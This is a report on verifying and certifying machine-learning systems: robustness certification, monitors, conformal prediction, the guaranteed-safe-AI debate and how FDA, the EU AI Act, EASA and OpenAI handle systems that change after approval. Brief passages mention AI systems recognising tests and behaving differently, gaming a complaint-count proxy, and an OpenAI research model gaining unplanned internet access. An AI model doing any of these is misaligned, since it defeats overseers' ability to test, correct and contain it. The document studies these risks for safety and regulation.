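Image generators usually end in sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that a verifier has to enclose between straight lines. The verifier may then find a false violation, one that lies between the lines but not on the curve. The method tightens the bounds only around these false violations, which keeps the problem small. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images it certified within 20 minutes each.

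| Images and alteration | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An uncertified image may have a real violation, or the verifier may only have run out of time.

Training on the expected alteration raised the certified share for slanted digits at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% with ordinary training to 86.6%. Two other training methods had almost the same accuracy on slanted digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but certified shares of 37.0% and 73.8%. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that robust training tends to raise certified robustness to such shifts.

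VNN-COMP also has a benchmark on slanted digits. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools settled all 72 of its problems in 2025, with 65 proofs and 7 violations. So the verifiers are good enough for networks of this size, and the weak point is the generator, G. A proof about slanted digits doesn't cover digits in fog. It may not even cover every slanted digit, because the theory behind G guarantees only that a real altered image is probably *close* to one G can produce, and only if G is well trained. A full guarantee would also need a robustness proof around every generated image.

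When a new kind of shift appears, the developer has to collect examples of it, retrain G and verify again. Wu and colleagues warn that the examples can be hard to collect, since they may require pictures of the same street at different times of day.

### A wrong environment model

The model monitor that Fulton and Platzer use can detect a wrong environment model only after the model has made a wrong prediction, and it can never establish that a model is right. For example, one reliable measurement of 3 refutes the model "these brakes always deliver 5 metres per second squared", but even a thousand measurements of 5 don't prove it, because another model may match all thousand and predict 3 once the brakes are hot. A model covers every speed, temperature and day, while the observations are finite, so other models always fit them equally well. The measurements are still useful because they rule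 out every model that predicted something else.

Statistics can replace certainty with a probability, but only by assuming that the future will be like the past. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Under that assumption, this limit holds with 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit rises to three failures per million miles.

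How quickly a monitor can detect a change depends on the size of the change and the noise in the measurements. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if false alarms are rare, even the best detector has a worst-case average delay of about

> ln(A) / K tests, with K = (drop)² / (2 × noise²)

where A is the average number of tests between false alarms. This form of K applies to normally distributed errors. Suppose a brake test has a typical error of 0.5 metres per second squared, and the operator accepts one false alarm in a million tests. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second.

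| Sudden drop in braking | Average tests before the alarm | Stopping distance after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 691 | 40.8 m |
| 0.5 | 28 | 44.4 m |
| 1.0 | 7 | 50 m |

Small changes take much longer to detect, but they also matter less. Until the detector raises an alarm, a shield would keep using the old stopping distance of 40 metres, so it needs an extra 10 metres if a drop of 1.0 is possible, however good the detector is. Someone has to decide what drop is possible, because that can't be determined from past data. The detection delay also depends on how often the car brakes, because an hour of steady cruising provides no tests.

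### What conformal prediction assumes

Conformal prediction, which NNV uses for large networks, needs no model of the environment. Suppose a program predicts stopping distances, and engineers compare its predictions with 99 real stops. They sort the errors and add the 90th smallest to every future prediction as a margin. If the next stop is *exchangeable* with the tests, meaning that all orders of the hundred stops were equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. The margin is therefore at least 90% likely to be large enough.

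If the conditions change, the guarantee weakens to

> probability that the margin is large enough ≥ 1 − α − d

where α is the accepted rate of misses, here 10%, and d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. If 20% of stops now take place on ice and the rest are as before, d is at most 0.2 and the guarantee falls to 70%. If every road freezes, d can be close to 1. The formula then guarantees nothing, and the margin from dry roads may be too small at every stop.

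To use the formula, an engineer needs an upper limit on d, but the 99 old stops contain no information about the new roads. Extensions of the method assume either that the shift is bounded or that someone can estimate it. For example, if 10% of the tests were on ice and 50% of future stops will be on ice, the engineer can give each icy test a weight of 5 and each dry test a weight of 0.56. This reweighting works if braking on ice hasn't changed and the tests included ice.

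In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès found a version that needs no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the target rate of misses after every stop:

> new target = old target + γ·(α − miss), where miss is 1 or 0

With α and the first target at 10% and γ = 0.05, the share of misses over 1,000 stops is certain to be between 8.1% and 11.9%, whatever the weather. However, three misses in a row from a target of 10% push it below zero, and the method then sets an infinite margin, so the car cannot drive. The method also responds to a miss only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a forecast of electricity demand but not when a miss is a collision.

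Even without a shift, the 90% guarantee is only an average over all stops. If one stop in ten is on ice, the margin could be too small at every icy stop and the guarantee would still hold.

### Requirements without a formula

Suppose an assistant tells a customer that a fund has never had a losing year, but doesn't mention that the fund is only two years old. The statement is true but misleads the customer, and a specification that only requires every sentence to be true would accept it.

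Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar requirement, that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the user's life, so a formula would need a very detailed model of the world. Requiring that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful avoids the need for that model, but then someone has to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system trains to reduce it, after which complaints can fall even if harm does not.

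No run-time monitor can check a requirement that nobody has stated. People discover the missing requirement later, when a customer complains or loses money, and a customer who doesn't realize they were misled may never complain. The delay has no upper limit, so no fixed margin is enough. An operator can limit the damage by keeping consequences reversible. For example, if most complaints arrive within 30 days, the operator could give customers 60 days to cancel.

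Specifying what happens inside the network is no easier at present. A developer might want to prove that a model never asserts something it internally represents as false. The formula would have to identify that representation in terms of neuron values, which is difficult while nobody has a complete account of the network's mechanisms. Further training makes this harder because it can change what a neuron represents. After an update, a formula about particular neurons might still be provable but no longer express the honesty property the developer wanted to prove.

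Sometimes a requirement on the whole system is easier to write than one on its parts. Nobody has a formula for which images contain a pedestrian, but "the car never touches anything while moving" is easy to state in terms of positions and speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend writing requirements for the whole system where possible. The difficulty is then in getting accurate positions and speeds from the car's cameras, as it is with a shield.

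### Data that the system has altered

Autonomous cars that reliably give way may cause human drivers to drive more aggressively around them as the drivers get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to show how a safety record from a million miles of careful driving could stop being valid.

This kind of shift is hard to detect because no single observation looks wrong. Drivers have always cut in occasionally, and now they do it more often. A monitor can detect the increase by counting, but showing that the autonomous cars caused it requires a comparison with ordinary cars on similar roads. Suppose drivers cut in dangerously close in 1% of encounters with ordinary cars and 2% with autonomous ones. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 2,300 encounters of each kind to have a good chance of finding the difference. One autonomous car with ten encounters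 a day would take most of a year to record that many, while a fleet of a thousand would take a few hours. Even that could be too late if the fleet's next update has already been trained on the new behaviour.

The margin has to cover how drivers could behave, not only how they have behaved. A shield that assumes another car can cut in at any legal distance remains valid as long as drivers respect that limit, but it makes the car drive more slowly than a shield based on past behaviour would.

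A network's actions can also remove the evidence that would reveal its mistakes. If a lender's network wrongly rejects a group of applicants, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Retraining on the remaining loans can't correct the error, and every monitor that uses those loans will miss it too. The lender could test for the error by approving a small random share of rejected applicants, though some of those loans would not be repaid. For a system that controls something dangerous, such experiments are often too risky.

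### A specification that has gone out of date

An infusion pump might come with a proof that it never delivers more than 10 millilitres of a drug per hour. If the hospital switches to a solution of twice the strength, the pump still meets its specification, but a patient can receive twice the intended maximum dose.

A monitor that checks the specification will report no problem, because there is no violation. The first sign of trouble may be the patient's condition, hours later. A limit of 5 millilitres would have left enough margin to be safe with either solution until the next review, but some patients would have received too little of the old one.

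A better remedy is to record the assumptions behind the limit. If the specification states that the strength is 1 milligram per millilitre, the pump can read the actual strength from a barcode and stop when it doesn't match. This turns the outdated specification into a wrong environment model, which a monitor can detect before the pump delivers anything. But this works only for assumptions that somebody thought to record. For the rest, people have to revisit the specification regularly, as Wu and colleagues say verification teams in industry already do.

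### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a world model (here called an environment model), a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification in that model. They object to relying on tests because the inputs in use may differ from the test inputs, and because a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

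Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, replies in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone would still have to show that a world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong, and thinks a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that verify their products are safe for humans would require centuries of progress in biology.

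Andrew Dickson makes the same objection with examples from engineering. A formal tool checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in such missions. A simulation of the human body would need a model and initial data that nobody has. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Engineers use models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, but Dickson points out that they don't treat the results as guarantees.

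Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers that a model can be useful without being exact. It has to be a *conservative over-approximation*, one that allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. A grid operator doesn't need to predict tomorrow's demand exactly if a proof covers every demand from 30 to 45 gigawatts. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. This check is far easier than simulating a body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies.

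This reply deals well with the demand for exact simulation, but someone still has to show that the approximation leaves nothing out. Dickson mentions that a dangerous sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell's DNA, which a check on how viruses enter cells wouldn't catch. A wider model would cover more such cases, but fewer actions could be proved safe.

Ammann also defends guarantees that hold only with some probability. In the simplest version, from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system with a safety proof for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

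> (1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. To be 99% safe for that hour, it needs an ε of at most about 1 in 3.6 million. Establishing this by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 11 million steps without an error, or 300 hours in unchanging conditions, which is feasible for a warehouse robot. But at the same ε, the guarantee falls to about 79% over 24 hours, so it suits short periods followed by a new check. Ammann accepts short periods, with a monitor and a backup controller ready to take over.

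Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs to find only one course of action that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could happen. The planner's model might also be another network that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets others examine them.

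The two sides are closer on practical matters. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be used alongside other methods. Ammann doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on how individual people act, and sees more promise in electricity grids, supply chains and software. They still disagree about how much of the danger from AI lies in areas that people can model.

### What the funded projects have demonstrated

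The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme supports 22 theory projects that are together meant to define formal languages for world models, specifications and certificates.

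The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved so fast that training specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

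Ammann had become director by May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann makes cybersecurity the first area of application and considers international agreement on the original approach less likely than before. Ammann aims to reach "credible proof points" before the programme ends in late 2027, but reports no finished demonstration. ARIA's updated programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, describes demonstrations in areas such as grid balancing and clinical trials as future work.

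The best existing evidence comes from older work on software. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. A firewall is a sensible next step because people designed the protocols and data formats it handles, so its environment can be modelled far more accurately than road traffic or the human body. But even complete success with a firewall would provide little evidence about systems whose environment nobody designed.

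## What do regulators and certifiers accept from systems that change after approval?

Regulators have had to decide about learning systems without such demonstrations. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, which proposes a way to monitor them. Manufacturers generally lock these devices after authorisation, so the network in the hospital is the one that FDA reviewed. Locking avoids the problem of verifying a network that keeps changing, but a locked network can become less accurate as patients and equipment change. FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture this gradual decline because it isn't a reportable event.

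### Medical devices: approving a list of changes

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if FDA authorises both, it can make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps:

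- a description of each planned modification, including the performance it should achieve;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each modification;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together.

FDA recommends that the description cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. A program that reads lung scans could be retrained on more scans or adapted to another make of scanner, but it couldn't start diagnosing a different disease. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. If hospitals get different versions, the plan has to explain which local conditions justify the differences.

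The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The manufacturer sets the pass mark and the statistical tests in advance, then compares each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each monthly update were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by 12 points in a year without any update failing the comparison with its predecessor.

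A version that fails must not go into use, and the manufacturer must record the failure. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, which prevents it from testing until a version passes. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself, for example by lowering the pass mark, generally requires a new submission.

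Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through this procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers checked that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients.

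This kind of evidence limits how often a device can change. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases, and the manufacturer must show that an update detects more than 85%. By the usual statistical standards, the test needs about 360 patients with the disease to give the update a good chance of passing. If one scan in ten shows the disease, that means about 3,600 scans, ideally new ones for every update.

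Few manufacturers have used the route. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and co-workers found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the three parts above and a way to notify users. The researchers couldn't identify what deters manufacturers, but one likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee.

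FDA will consider plans that include automatic updates, taking into account the device's benefits and risks, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for those updates. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* rightly warns that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

### The European Union: changes determined in advance

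The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest requirements to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets these requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, explains that a new assessment is necessary after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

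Under *Recital 128* of the Act, a system may adapt automatically after sale without a new assessment, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and covered them in the first assessment, and that the system stays within the limits of that assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

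The uncertainty affects ordinary updates. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer periodically retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment covered, so a provider has a reason to describe the permitted changes as broadly as it can.

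Another of CERRE's examples shows how an approved change to one system can affect another. A hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second to raise an alarm if the patient deteriorates afterwards. The second system uses the risk score to set its alarm threshold. An update to the first system, made under an approved plan, improves its accuracy for elderly patients but changes what a given score means. The alarm system may then perform worse, although nobody has modified it.

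EU product rules also say that after a substantial modification, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This is easy to apply to a machine with a new motor and an old frame, but retraining can change every output of a network. A proof that bounds the difference between two versions could show which behaviour has stayed the same, though only for networks small enough to verify.

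Article 15(4) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The lender that never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid faces this risk. The provision sets no numerical limit, so a lender could comply by reducing the bias without proving that it is gone. The Act relies on monitoring after sale to catch risks that emerge as a system learns.

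None of these requirements for high-risk systems apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now:

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
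| AI in machinery, through separate rules that the Commission has to write | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation also exempts designs already on the market. A provider that sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without certification, unless the design changes significantly. If new parameters count as a significant change, a system that learns in use would lose the exemption, and providers would have a reason to sell a locked network shortly before the deadline and never improve it.

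Medical device manufacturers tend to sell static models in Europe because of the cost of new assessments, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would add predetermined change control plans to EU device law, but these too would cover only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate.

### Aviation: learning stops before approval

The AI Act applies to civil aviation only indirectly. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, but the existing aviation authorities, mainly the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), keep their own procedures.

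EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in the way a network learns. The applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data represent them, trains the network, and checks how well it handles new and disturbed inputs. The applicant also separately checks the program that will run on the aircraft, because converting a trained network for aircraft hardware can change what it computes.

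EASA's guidance covers only networks that learn before approval and stay frozen afterwards, so it offers no way to approve a network that learns in flight. A retrained network is a change to the approved design. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning the guidance into detailed specifications. The SAE and EUROCAE standards bodies began work in 2019 on a joint standard for aviation AI, ARP6983/ED-324, and limited its first issue to models trained offline. The network on NASA's F-15 did learn in flight, but the F-15 was a research aircraft with a conventional controller ready to take over.

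Formal methods have a clearer role in aviation than in medicine. European rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which in practice means no more than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Certifiers therefore also rely on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system. Since 2011, a supplement to the main software standard, known as DO-333 in the United States and ED-216 in Europe, has allowed manufacturers to replace some tests of conventional software with formal proofs, provided the method is sound.

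EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how to extend this to neural networks in *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (2023). Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The properties to verify included stability, meaning that a small disturbance in the sensor readings can't change the estimate much. EASA regards formal methods as one possible way to provide such evidence but doesn't require them.

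### AI laboratories: a review for each version

Developers of large language models also release successive versions of their systems, but they usually decide for themselves whether a version is ready. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes one review before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that the evidence shows a system is safe enough. A safety case can include a formal proof, but for a large language model it has to rest mainly on tests, monitoring and restrictions on what the model can do.

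A review between stages can't prevent harm within a stage. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures work somewhat like a shield, because they restrict a model while its parameters are still changing and before anyone has approved it.

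It is also hard to tell where testing ends and release begins. CERRE describes how developers put unreleased models on public comparison sites, or send some users' requests to a new version to see how those users react. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, and it is unclear which of these practices the exemption covers.

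A fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour either. An assistant that saves notes about a user will answer differently next month with the same parameters, because the notes are part of its learned state. New tools, data sources or standing instructions can also give a system abilities that the reviewers never tested. CERRE suggests that regulators consider these changes to the surrounding system as well as changes to the model.

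### What does approval attach to?

| Institution | What it approves | Can the system learn in use? | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | a version and a described set of changes | possibly, within limits set in the plan | not required; the guidance describes tests and statistics |
| EU AI Act | the assessed system, including changes determined in advance | yes, within the assessed limits | not required |
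| EASA | a fixed version, developed by an approved method | not under the 2024 guidance | possible evidence, not required |
| OpenAI | a fixed version at each stage | the parameters stay fixed; stored data can change | optional part of a safety case |

None of the four approves a developer's process alone and then trusts the developer to make whatever changes that process allows. FDA tried something close to this in a pilot programme with nine companies from 2017 to 2022. It assessed the companies' general quality and safety practices, hoping to review their individual products less closely, but concluded that such a system would need a new law. A predetermined change control plan is more limited because it ties the process to particular changes and pass marks.

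Formal proof could fit into these arrangements without new legislation. FDA's guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the legal requirements. A safe parameter region would be a natural way to set limits on automatic updates. The manufacturer would still need clinical evidence that the sample used to derive it represents current patients and that the updates help them.

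A certifier would also have to trust the verifier. In aviation, a manufacturer that relies on a tool's output without checking it has to *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it is dependable. Qualifying a large verifier that changes every year would be hard, but if the verifier produced certificates, the manufacturer would only have to qualify the small certificate checker.
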